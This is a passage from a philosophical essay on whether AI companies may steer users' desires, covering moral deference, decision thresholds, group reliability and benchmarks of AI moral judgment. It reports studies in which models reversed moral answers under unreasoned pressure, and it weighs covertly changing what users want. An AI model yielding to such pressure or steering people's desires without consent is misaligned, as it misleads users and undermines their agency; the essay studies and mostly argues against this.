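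A model that followed either company's rules would not decide by itself to put its users off meat. It is less clear what would happen if a recipe company built an app on such a model and asked it to list lentil dishes first. OpenAI lets developers direct their own applications within its boundaries, and the request might seem as harmless as a vegetarian restaurant's menu. Faithfulness to human intent gives little protection once the steering has worked, because users would then want lentils and the assistant would be following their intent by recommending them. The commitment to human agency is more relevant, since it concerns whether people can still think about what they want.

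The companies' rules also encourage certain desires. An assistant that keeps asking users what they think, and seldom tells them what to value, may teach millions of people to prize independent judgment. Some religious and traditional communities would consider that a mistake. The companies can offer the same defense the fallibilist gave for teaching curiosity, which is that people who learn to judge for themselves can reject what they have been taught.

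## Whether a more reliable AI moral judge would justify steering

Anthropic and OpenAI both instruct their models not to steer people with an agenda of their own. That is sensible if the models are about as likely to be wrong as their users. But premise 2 of the fallibilist argument, that whoever steers may be mistaken, would be much weaker if the steerer were hardly ever mistaken. Suppose an AI answers moral questions correctly 99 times in 100, far more often than people do. The forgiveness company asks it whether it is good to want to forgive people who aren't sorry, and the AI answers that it is. The company then has to decide whether this answer justifies changing what its users want.

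### The case for deferring

Moral deference means accepting a moral claim because it comes from a trusted source, without grasping the reasons for it. Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues that morality sometimes requires it. Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, describes the main example, in which Enoch has to vote on whether to fund a war. He has an opinion, but his friend Alon usually gets such questions right, and Enoch always ends up agreeing with him.

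1. Other things being equal, people ought to minimise their risk of wronging others.
2. If an adviser is more likely to be right about a moral question, following the adviser lowers that risk.
3. Nothing that people lose by deferring, such as autonomy or moral understanding, is important enough to justify the extra risk.
4. So people ought to defer.

The third step is the controversial one. Enoch defends it by arguing that risking wrongs to others to improve one's own moral understanding would be self-defeating, since the point of moral understanding is to help us treat others well. This argument is convincing in the case of the war, where other people would die for the sake of the voter's moral education. It is less convincing when only the person deciding would suffer from a mistake.

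An AI adviser makes the argument stronger. If someone gets 80 moral questions in 100 right and the AI gets 99, they would make 20 mistakes by relying on their own judgment and one by relying on the AI's. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to an AI far more capable than any human. Such an AI's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so according to his "principle of epistemic deference" we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. Bostrom worried that programming an AI with our present values would lock in our mistakes, and suggested leaving it to work out more of the answer for itself. Fallibilists can hardly dismiss this reasoning, because they also think our moral beliefs may be wrong, which gives us a reason to listen to anything that makes fewer mistakes.

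Moral realists have a further reason to take deference seriously. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* discusses a puzzle that the philosopher Sarah McGrath raised for them. Nobody finds it strange if Luc asks a geography expert where Tartu is and believes her when she says it is in Estonia. If moral facts are as objective as geographical ones, it should be just as natural to ask an expert whether eating meat is wrong and simply believe the answer. But many people find that odd, and realists have to either explain why it is odd or conclude that these people are mistaken.

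### What people lose by deferring

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, explains why moral deference seems odd without giving up objective moral truth. Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that gives correct answers to moral questions, such as whether animal suffering makes it wrong to eat a tasty steak. Howell accepts that the user may then know the answer, but thinks this knowledge may be cut off from the rest of the user's character. Someone who learns from a good critic that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera may believe it without wanting to hear it. Similarly, a person may learn from the app that giving to the needy is right and still feel a selfish pang whenever they give, whereas a generous person's beliefs, feelings and motives support one another.

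Enoch also accepts that moral deference is "fishy", although often justified. *Moral Deference*, a summary of the argument, again appeals to emotions to explain the fishiness. Moral emotions respond to the particular things that are good or bad, such as a pig's pain, rather than to the bare fact that something is wrong, and people who defer may know only that fact.

This creates a problem for opponents of steering. If deferring is deficient because the right feelings don't come with the right belief, an AI could supply the feelings too. It could tell a user that giving is right and also make the user enjoy giving. Howell's own character Ursula suggests that the result might be rather good. She has no moral theory and is bad at explaining her actions, but she reliably feels and does the right thing, and Howell finds something very admirable about her. An AI with excellent moral judgment could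 perhaps get millions of people to feel and act as reliably as she does.

Howell thinks that Ursula still lacks the more complete virtue that Aristotle described. Because she doesn't understand why her actions are right, she may not know what to do in unfamiliar cases and may teach her children badly. Virtue also requires a person's feelings and beliefs to fit together, which is hard to achieve by changing one desire. A user who has lost all resentment towards a thief may still believe that thieves should apologise before anyone forgives them. To remove the conflict, the AI would have to change that belief too, and then perhaps the user's views about fairness and self-respect, so steering that produced a coherent character would have to change much of it.

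Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, emphasises the loss of understanding. For Hills, someone who understands why eating pigs is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words and draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as eating octopuses. People acquire these abilities by practice, the way they learn to ride a bicycle, so an adviser usually can't pass them on by stating the answer. Hills thinks these abilities also affect the moral worth of what people do. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

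Covaci questions this last claim. If the adviser's verdict rests on the right reasons, the shopkeeper may be acting for those reasons indirectly, and it is unclear why that shouldn't count. Covaci objects instead to repeated deference, because people who defer don't exercise their capacity to weigh reasons, and if they defer often enough, that capacity declines or never develops. This is a bigger problem with an AI than with a friend like Alon, because an AI can answer every moral question its user has.

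Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, denies that any of these losses is an objection to deferring. In the paper's example, a man with a tiny apartment and a baby has a poor cousin from the country who needs somewhere to stay while interviewing for a job. The man could let his cousin sleep on the floor, pay for a modest hotel or ask a friend with a spare couch, and he has no idea whether generosity requires him to pay. He asks Gina, whom he knows to be a reliable judge of generosity. She tells him that the friend's couch is perfectly good, and that he should offer the floor as well so that his cousin doesn't feel unwelcome. He believes her, although he can't see why she is right.

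Sreenivasan agrees that it would be better if the host understood. But if he can't understand, his only alternatives to deferring are to guess or do nothing, and neither would give him any understanding either. The value of understanding therefore gives him no reason against deferring. If he could work out the answer and ought to, his mistake is deciding not to work it out, rather than deferring itself, since he would make the same mistake by guessing.

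If an AI's moral reasoning were beyond human comprehension, this argument would apply to everyone. Hills also allows that some people do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, and then obey. But people who accept advice can still try to understand it later. The host can offer his cousin the couch today and work out next week why Gina was right. Steering, however, can remove the interest that would have led someone to ask why.

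In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen treats Enoch as one extreme and Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), which gives strong reasons against trusting moral testimony, as the other. Knutzen argues that forming a moral belief on trust is often fine, but that there is something disappointing about holding it for twenty years with no other basis. Nobody would object if a person still relied on a friend's word after twenty years for a fact about the mating habits of arctic foxes, but it would be more troubling if the friend's word were still the person's only reason for thinking it wrong to hunt the foxes to extinction. The best cases for moral deference are urgent decisions that people can think about again afterwards, and permanent steering makes it less likely that they will.

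### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

People who trust an AI also have to decide what to do with their own reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes "AI Preemptionism", the view that the verdict of an AI that is a recognised authority replaces the user's own reasons. If the AI is right more often than the user, the argument goes, any compromise between their opinions risks making the user less accurate. Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which users add the AI's verdict to their other reasons and give it substantial weight.

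The forgiveness company was 70% confident that the desire was good before it asked the AI. If it lets the AI's verdict replace its own reasons, its confidence becomes 0.99. If it treats the verdict as further evidence, and the AI is equally reliable whichever answer is true, Bayes' theorem gives

(0.7 × 0.99) / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01) ≈ 0.996.

The difference is tiny, and it would also have been small if the AI had answered that the desire was bad. The company's confidence would then have fallen to 0.01 on the first view and about 0.02 on the second. If the AI were right only 80% of the time, the same answer would reduce the company's confidence to 0.2 on the first view and about 0.37 on the second. The company's own reasons therefore matter much more when the AI is less reliable.

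Keeping one's own reasons is sometimes the less cautious policy. After a favourable answer from the weaker AI, the company's confidence would rise to 0.8 if it relied on that answer alone, but to about 0.9 if it combined the answer with its own reasons. The calculation also assumes that the AI hasn't already taken the company's reasons into account. If it has, the company is counting them twice, as Ann did when an AI repeated her own opinion and she took it for independent support.

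Lange's case against preemption mostly concerns cases where the AI is wrong. A record of success may lead users to assume that the AI has considered everything they know. The AI may also show no hesitation or self-doubt that would warn them of an error. This applies more to an X-ray classifier than to a chatbot that explains itself, though a fluent explanation can also conceal a mistake. People who get most of their information through AI may find it hard to discover that they trust it too much.

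Under Lange's rule, users should defer to the AI by default but reconsider if the question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have reasons that the AI probably didn't consider. The rule works only for users who can still recognise these exceptions. A woman's lingering anger at her brother might be a sign that the AI has overlooked something about how he treated her. If the company steers her away from that anger, she loses a reason to question the AI's verdict. This makes Lange's rule harder for her to follow, even though the company never told her to stop thinking.

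### Believing the judge, obeying it and being changed by it

Suppose this woman's brother stole from her and isn't sorry. She could believe the AI when it answers that forgiving him would be good. She could follow its advice and invite him to dinner. Or the AI could change her so that she wants to forgive him. People who argue that the AI's reliability justifies steering tend to treat these as the same, but she can believe the AI or follow its advice without the AI changing what she wants. She can even follow the advice without believing it. Howell gives the example of someone who wears whichever shirt his wife recommends without forming an opinion about whether it looks best.

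If she believes the AI, she has a reason to forgive her brother and perhaps a reason to wish she felt differently. She might then ask the assistant to help her let go of her anger, and restraint allows it to help. But a company that changes her desires without asking has made that decision for her, and its reason for thinking forgiveness is good, however strong, doesn't show that it had the right to do so.

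In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues against the idea that the wisest people should rule. Estlund thinks some people probably do know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to be obeyed. Estlund suggests replying to a would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a dentist may know that a patient eats too much sugar, but has no right to slip her something that makes sugar taste foul.

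Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which Covaci discusses, is much more favorable to experts. It holds that an authority is normally legitimate if people would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. An AI with superior moral judgment could meet that condition. But Raz makes an exception for matters on which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly, and whom to forgive may well be one of them. Authorities, as Raz describes them, also impose duties to act but leave people free to think what they like. A driver who obeys a speed limit may still think it absurd and campaign to abolish it. So even if Raz is right that better judgment can create a duty to obey, it doesn't follow that anyone may change the driver's mind by other means.

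Estlund also thinks authority can exist without actual consent if refusing consent would be wrong. If a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, he can't escape the duty by saying he never agreed to take orders. That is plausible, but again the attendant acquires only a right to give orders. If she had a drug that would make passengers enjoy bandaging strangers, the emergency would not obviously entitle her to use it on someone who was already helping.

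### How confident the steerer would have to be

The company might answer that these are reasons about consent and authority, and that the fallibilist promised a reason based on error. The example about forgiveness shows how much of that reason survives. Steering was worth 10 if the desire was good and −20 if it was bad, and waiting reduced the possible gain from 10 to 9. Let *p* again be the chance that the company is mistaken. If steering is irreversible, doing it at once is worth

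10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*.

Now suppose that by waiting the company would certainly learn the truth. It would then steer only if the desire was good, so waiting is worth 9(1 − *p*). Steering at once is better when

*p* < 1/21,

which means that the company is more than about 95% confident. At its original confidence of 70%, the company did far better to wait. At 99%, waiting is worth 8.91 and steering at once is worth 9.7. The company should therefore act immediately, although it could have learned the truth for certain by waiting and can never undo a mistake.

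Waiting is unlikely to give the company certain knowledge, and the less it would learn by waiting, the less confident it needs to be to justify steering at once. If waiting gave it only a 50% chance of learning the truth, it should steer at once when it was more than about 91% confident. Sufficiently reliable advice can therefore defeat the argument from option value, even when that argument makes generous assumptions about what people will learn.

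The threshold depends on the stakes, however. Waiting costs the company some amount *d* if the desire is good, and saves it the loss *L* if the desire is bad. Compared with waiting for certain knowledge, steering at once is better only when

*p* < *d* / (*L* + *d*).

In the example *L* is 20 and *d* is 1. If a mistake were ten times as bad, the company would need to be about 99.5% confident, so an AI that was right 99% of the time would not be good enough on its own. The threshold would be the same if the company could check the answer in a tenth of the time, making *d* 0.1. Even a company with an excellent adviser should usually make a quick check before doing something permanent.

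The company's confidence also depends on how sure it is of the AI's reliability. If it is 90% sure that the AI is right 99 times in 100, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is no better than a coin toss, the verdict alone justifies only about 94% confidence, just below the original threshold.

### One judge or many

A company that trusted such an AI would probably steer its users on moral questions other than forgiveness too. If it followed the AI on 100 independent questions, the chance that the AI would be right about all of them is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.63.

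As with Williams's fifteen practices, a probable mistake somewhere doesn't by itself show that the company should hold back. If each question is like the one about forgiveness, steering on all 100 is still worth 970. The fallibilist should worry about how the mistakes are distributed. Imagine a hundred million people who think independently and each get 99 of the 100 questions right, which is also the AI's expected score. On each question, about a million people are wrong and 99 million are right, so those who are wrong can easily find someone to correct them. If everybody follows the AI, they are all wrong about the same question, on average one in the hundred, and nobody is left to correct them.

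Real people are much less reliable than this, but a group can be far more reliable than its members. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. With about 130 such people, the majority is as reliable as the AI.

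The group of 101 would be useful even though the AI is slightly better. If the group's errors are also independent of the AI's, the two will disagree about roughly three questions in 100, and the AI will be right about two of these and wrong about one. Both will be wrong about the same question only about once in 5,000. People could therefore discover about 98% of the AI's mistakes by looking again at the questions on which the AI and the group disagree. This works only if the people in the group haven't already adopted the AI's views, because they would then tend to make the same mistakes.

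But human errors are correlated too. Neighbours have similar upbringings, read the same news and often benefit from the same injustices. Suppose that everybody follows local custom on half of all questions and judges independently on the other half, and that custom is right 60% of the time. The majority of 101 people is then right about 79% of the time. Adding a million more people would raise this only to 80%. If everyone always followed custom, a crowd of any size would be right no more often than one person.

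When each member of a large group is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even less reliable than a single member. If each of 101 people has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. This may have been roughly the situation with slavery in ancient Rome, where asking more citizens would hardly have helped. An AI that was right 99 times in 100 would be far more reliable than such a crowd.

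Correlated errors also make people a poorer check on the AI. A crowd that is right 79% of the time, with errors independent of the AI's, would disagree with it on about 22 questions in 100. The AI would be right on about 21 of those, and the crowd would still miss about a fifth of the AI's mistakes. If the AI had learned its morals from the crowd's writings, the two would probably share more mistakes, and the check would be weaker still. The fallibilist's argument from independent judgment is therefore a poor defence of public opinion as it stands, but a much better argument for having people with different upbringings, habits and advisers, some of whom will want things the AI considers bad.

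### If the judge recommends steering

If the AI is a good judge of morals, it should also be a good judge of whether the company may steer its users, so the company should ask it that too. Knowing that forgiveness is good doesn't settle the question, just as Gina's reliability about generosity doesn't settle what the host should do all things considered. If the AI answers that steering people without their permission is wrong, anyone who accepts Enoch's argument should defer to that answer and leave users alone.

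An AI that recommends steering is a harder case for the fallibilist, who can't simply repeat Estlund's point that expertise doesn't confer authority. Whether it does is itself a moral question, and by assumption the AI answers moral questions better than Estlund does. The AI's reliability does not entail a right to steer, but its recommendation would be strong evidence that steering was permissible.

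The fallibilist can still point out that this verdict needs more support than any other. A mistake about forgiveness does limited harm, but a mistaken verdict that the AI may steer on every question could also stop people from noticing the AI's mistakes, including that verdict. With *L* that large, an adviser that was wrong one time in a hundred might fall well short of the threshold.

A more reliable AI also makes restraint more valuable, because restraint lets people take its advice. If its judgment is that good, many users will have reason to trust it, and some will ask for help changing what they want. Suppose 80% of the people whom steering would have improved would change this way. Steering them would then gain the company only a little time, and most of the remaining gain would come from steering the other 20%. Most of those people have heard the advice and rejected it, so it would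 be especially hard to justify changing them secretly by saying they would have agreed.

A sufficiently reliable judge removes one common reason for restraint, that the steerer is too likely to be wrong about a particular desire. This is clearest when delay would be harmful and a mistake would be small or easy to reverse. Reliability also weakens the complaint about lost understanding in cases where people could not have understood the answer anyway. But it doesn't give the company anyone's consent, and it doesn't answer Mill's arguments for restraint that don't depend on the risk of error. A fallibilist reason for restraint also remains when steering happens at scale. Even a very good judge makes some mistakes, and people who think and want differently from it may be the only ones who can find them. The company therefore has a strong reason not to remove every user's resentment, even if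 this argument gives it little reason to leave a single user's in place.

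## How reliable AI moral judgment is and how anyone could tell

The example of the forgiveness company assumed that its AI gave the right advice 99 times in 100. A real company would have to find out how reliable its AI was. Researchers have tried several ways of measuring moral judgment in AI models, and the results range from discouraging to impressive. Much of the difference comes from what they chose to measure.

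### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, tests how AI models reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas. In one, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue to the summit for medical research when the team's most reliable climber is showing early signs of altitude sickness. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 grading criteria for each dilemma, 23,018 in all, each weighted from −3 to +3. An answer about the expedition gains three points for considering that the strongest climber's illness may mean danger for the others, and loses three for recommending that the team leave the sick climber behind.

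A separate AI model checked answers against the criteria, and it agreed with human graders about as well as they agreed with each other. On 500 of the dilemmas, the final answers of 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, averaged 72.3 out of 100, while the reasoning they wrote before answering averaged 55.0. The models were good at avoiding harmful advice and worse at explaining how competing considerations bear on one another. Their reasoning scores barely correlated with their scores in mathematics or programming, so progress in those subjects may not carry over to ethics.

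The experts' own scores also look low. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote essays of about 500 words that were meant to be excellent, and by the same formula these averaged 53 and 55 for the two groups of writers. The models' final answers scored higher than the philosophers' essays, but the comparison is rough because the models answered more dilemmas and usually wrote longer answers, which have more chances to satisfy a criterion.

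The two groups of experts argued for opposite conclusions, and their scores did not differ significantly. Chiu and colleagues wanted this result because they think the dilemmas have more than one defensible answer. But if there is a truth about whether the expedition should turn back, one essay in each pair reached the wrong conclusion and lost no points for it. An answer even loses three points if it calls either option universally correct. A company could learn from a high score that its AI thinks about many of the right things, but not that it reaches the right conclusions.

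### Listing what matters

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this test underrates the models because the philosophers wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote open-ended answers, and a single answer is unlikely to mention everything relevant. They therefore asked models to write lists of criteria too, for 100 of the dilemmas, and had another model check how much of the philosophers' content the lists contained. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists contained 83.6% of it, GPT-5.4's 88.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's 89.0%. The same models' open-ended answers scored between 68 and 72.

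They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the instructions allowed. After they used AI models to rewrite these criteria, the average score for ordinary answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The models' lists contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers' lists, though many of these concerned how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers and the models each had about 900 points that the other lacked.

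But very small models did almost as well. LLaMA 3.2 3B, which can run on a laptop, captured 81.2% of the philosophers' content, and the slightly larger LLaMA 3.1 8B captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models' ordinary answers scored only about 54. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have most of the relevant moral knowledge and need better training in how to use it. The task may also be easy, because a long list of sensible considerations will overlap with almost anyone else's. One could test this by grading a list written for a different dilemma. If that list also captured most of the philosophers' points, the high scores would show very little about moral insight.

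Even a model that lists every relevant consideration still has to weigh them, which is the hardest part. People who argue about eating meat can usually name the same considerations, such as the pig's suffering, the pleasure of eating bacon and the farmer's livelihood, but they disagree about how much each one matters. Zhu and Lazar think their results show that models can both identify and weigh considerations, but they accept that their method can't fully test whether a recommendation follows from the weighing. They also say that a model might write excellent lists and still fail in messier situations, where it has to notice for itself what is morally important.

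### Standing up to pressure

A reliable judge should be easier to talk out of a wrong answer than a right one. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models this way on 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers. The models first answered every question without interference, then again with a note attached, such as one claiming that leading experts "definitively state" that option B is the only correct answer. The notes gave no reasons. Kim and Flanigan varied the strength of the notes, the answer they favored, and whether they appealed to experts or to majority opinion, and collected 972,000 responses.

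On factual questions, a strong note pointing to the right answer corrected 40.2% of the models' mistakes, while a note pointing to the wrong answer reversed 31.8% of their correct answers. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. The average ratio of good changes to bad ones was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Asking the models to reason before answering raised both moral figures to about 51%, and telling them to judge independently lowered both to about 17%, but neither instruction made them noticeably better at telling correct notes from misleading ones.

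Kim and Flanigan call this "direction-blind" compliance. But before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the answer key only 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing, which makes the main result much less surprising. In both conditions the note contradicts the model's original answer, and the only difference is whether the key agreed with that answer. If the key is unrelated to how a model judges moral questions, the model should change its answer equally often in both conditions, however good its judgment is.

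The models may have been guessing, but there are also reasons to doubt the questions. On moral questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, only about 51% of their answers matched the answer key, compared with 78% on factual questions. A shared habit, such as preferring option A, could produce this pattern, as could unclear questions or unreliable labels. The questions came from ETHICS, an older collection. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a study that compares people's moral reasons with those of models, used only ETHICS items that were short and clear and that plausibly depended on moral considerations. Kim and Flanigan don't treat the labels as moral truth, but their measure depends on the labels being meaningful.

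A note that gave no reasons changed more than a third of the models' moral answers, which remains worrying. In the seven models whose confidence could be measured, misleading notes changed 41% of even the most confident moral answers that had matched the key, and 19% of comparable factual answers. The two steadiest models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, changed their moral answers only 10% to 15% of the time. All nine models are old by now, and neither this study nor the two based on the philosophers' criteria tests the strongest models of late 2026, so it would be rash to assume that those models are, or are not, as easily swayed.

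### Whether users would notice

Tests may not settle how reliable an AI is, and *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that users could find out by experience. The paper reports three experiments in the United Kingdom with everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online.

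In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written. Some believed it came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Those who read altruistic advice gave more altruistic answers than those who read selfish advice, by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale. People rated the supposed human as more trustworthy but were no more likely to take that person's advice.

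In the next experiment, 490 people asked an AI adviser for help with other problems before it advised them on a moral dilemma. The researchers had instructed the adviser to give half of them useless answers to those first problems. For example, it told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People who got useless answers rated the adviser far lower. Yet when it then gave sensible-looking advice about the dilemma, they changed their answers about as much as people whose adviser had been helpful all along.

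The last experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for a selfish recommendation. One group read good reasons, and another read only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma. Both groups' answers moved about 7 points towards selfishness. A third group read, as reasons, that laptops can become sentient and that aliens might reward a shrewd sale, and their answers moved about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check advice for obvious nonsense but don't weigh the reasons, and defer to it if it seems good enough.

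That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Everyone knows why a person might want an extra $100, so the good reasons may have told people nothing new. A surprising argument might have persuaded them more than a recommendation without reasons did. But the second experiment suggests that we can't count on users to expose an unreliable moral adviser, because people deferred to one they had just watched fail. The case for moral deference depends on having a reliable adviser.

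People seem to care about reasons when they choose an adviser. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and offered each a choice of three AI advisers. The most popular, with 40% of choices, reasoned from the person's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to consider opposing views. But people were choosing reasons that fitted values they already had, so someone whose values were badly mistaken would tend to pick an adviser that shared the mistake.

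### The problem with an answer key

Testing a moral judge on its verdicts requires a list of correct verdicts, which people have to write. *Position* (2026), a review of such tests, says that existing ones mainly assess whether models reproduce the distribution of human values. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) that most studies compare models with a "ground truth" even though reasonable people disagree about morality. A moral realist can accept that a ground truth exists and still doubt that the researchers' list matches it.

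Suppose a moral test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the answer key, written by people, is right on 90 of them. A perfect moral judge would score 90. An AI that repeated human opinion would score 100, despite being wrong ten times. The AI from the earlier example, which is right 99 times in 100, would score about 89 if its errors were unrelated to the key's. The test would therefore rank both better judges below the AI that repeated human opinion. Respectable citizens writing such a key in Pennsylvania in 1738 would have marked Benjamin Lay's opposition to slavery wrong.

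Such tests are still worth running, because an answer key made up of very secure moral claims would reveal a bad judge, such as an AI that approves of torturing cats for fun. But the tests can't identify an AI that judges better than the people who wrote the key, and only such an AI's judgment could justify steering.

An AI's answers are easier to check in mathematics than in ethics. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a program such as Lean check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The program doesn't need to be able to find the proof, and it will accept a correct proof even if every expert believed the theorem was false. People can therefore trust each theorem an AI proves this way, even if the AI is far better at mathematics than they are and they don't know how reliable it is in general.

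A program can check some moral reasoning in the same way. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) took dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to confirm that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The solver could establish that a character had to break one of the duties, but not which one the character should break. A program could also confirm that eating pork is wrong if it is wrong to kill any animal that can suffer, but people who eat pork reject that premise. Mathematicians also have to accept axioms without proof, but they disagree about them far less than people disagree about moral premises.

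### Consistency and persuasive argument

Researchers can look for contradictions in an AI's moral verdicts even without an answer key. If an AI approves of an act when the question lists it first but condemns it when it is listed second, at least one verdict is wrong, and researchers can detect the error without knowing which. Snoswell and colleagues recommend relying more on tests of consistency and reasonableness. But passing a consistency test rules out only one kind of fault, since a thoroughly consistent defender of slavery would pass.

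Training can also make a model more consistent fairly easily without improving anything else. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a small model, Gemma-4, write competing arguments about their dilemmas and judge which were best. They then trained it to argue more like the winners. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. Its moral judgment seemed no better. When two people in a conflict each told their own side, it agreed with both of them about as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%). Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

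The experiment is also evidence against using persuasiveness to test an AI's moral judgment. The model and human raters largely agreed on which arguments were good, so the training rewarded roughly what people find convincing. It favoured words like "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style the researchers tracked, so the model learned to sound decisive.

Mill would have asked for tougher critics, people who reject the AI's conclusion and would try their hardest to refute it. If an AI's arguments persuaded committed meat-eaters who had plenty of time and expert help, that would be better evidence than the approval of passers-by. A simple control, which would work even if nobody knew the right answer, is to have the AI argue for the opposite conclusion to a similar group of critics. If it persuades them just as often, its success reflects skill at debate and is not evidence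 for either conclusion.

AI critics would be cheaper but may be too easily persuaded. When Chiu and colleagues replaced three models' own reasoning with an expert's essay for the opposite choice, the models switched sides between 81% and 92% of the time. Human critics, by contrast, can be stubbornly wrong. A perfect argument against slavery would have failed to convince many slave owners, so failure to persuade is weak evidence of error. The test also needs critics who still disagree, and a company that had already steered its users away from meat would have trouble finding any.

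### Agreement between systems

Agreement between AI systems, like agreement between people, is good evidence that they are right only if they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose two systems each answer 90% of yes-or-no moral questions correctly and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, they are right almost 99% of the time.

Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because developers train most systems on much the same writing. Suppose both systems have absorbed the same human error on five questions in every hundred, and their other mistakes are independent. When they agree, they are now right only about 94% of the time.

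Kim and Flanigan's results show how hard it is to interpret agreement among models. When seven of their nine models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, either the models or the key could have been right, and the models could have shared a bias. Developers could make agreement more informative by training systems on writing from traditions that had little contact with each other. If one system trained on classical Chinese texts and another trained on medieval Arabic texts both condemned a practice that their sources accepted, their agreement would be hard to explain as copying. Even then, both sets of texts would contain any moral bias that evolution gave the whole human species.

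### Learning from old texts

The remaining test is whether an AI can improve on the moral opinions it learned from. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1700, most of which took slavery for granted, and ask it whether slavery is wrong. If it reasoned its way to supporting abolition, it would be right where most of its sources were wrong, which tests based on agreement with present opinion can't show. ProgressGym trained models on texts from separate centuries, but to study whether AI systems could follow changes in values, not whether a model could improve on the moral views of its own century.

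The test would be easy to design or run badly. Some early texts do condemn slavery, including a 1688 protest by Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, and a model might simply repeat them, though picking out the few dissenters who were right would still be impressive. Researchers who know the answer they want could keep rephrasing the question until they got it. A model that favoured every reform would also pass, so the test should include reforms that enlightened people once supported and most people now regret, such as eugenics for a model trained on texts up to 1900. With ten good reforms and ten bad ones, a model guessing at random would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts. Old texts are scarce, so the model would be weaker than current ones, and its failure would prove little.

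People today would still decide which answers count as correct, so a model would be marked wrong for avoiding any moral mistake we are making now. However, the abolition of slavery is about as safe an example of moral progress as there is. A model that discovered several moral truths as secure as the wrongness of slavery, from sources that mostly denied them, would have shown an ability that might extend to questions we haven't settled. But whatever helps a model recognize the errors of 1700 may not help it recognize ours.

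Such evidence is worth less the more easily an AI that merely echoes educated opinion could produce it. Suppose the forgiveness company thinks its AI is equally likely to be a good judge, right 99 times in 100, or an echo, right 80 times in 100. The AI then passes a test that the good judge would be three times as likely to pass as the echo. The company should now be 75% confident that it has the good judge, and about 94% confident in the AI's verdict on forgiveness if it relies on that verdict alone. This is just short of the 95% it needed for permanent steering when waiting would reveal the truth. Passing a second test that was equally informative and fully independent would raise its confidence in the verdict to about 97%. Tests that compare an AI's verdicts with present opinion can't supply this evidence, because an echo would pass them more easily than the good judge.
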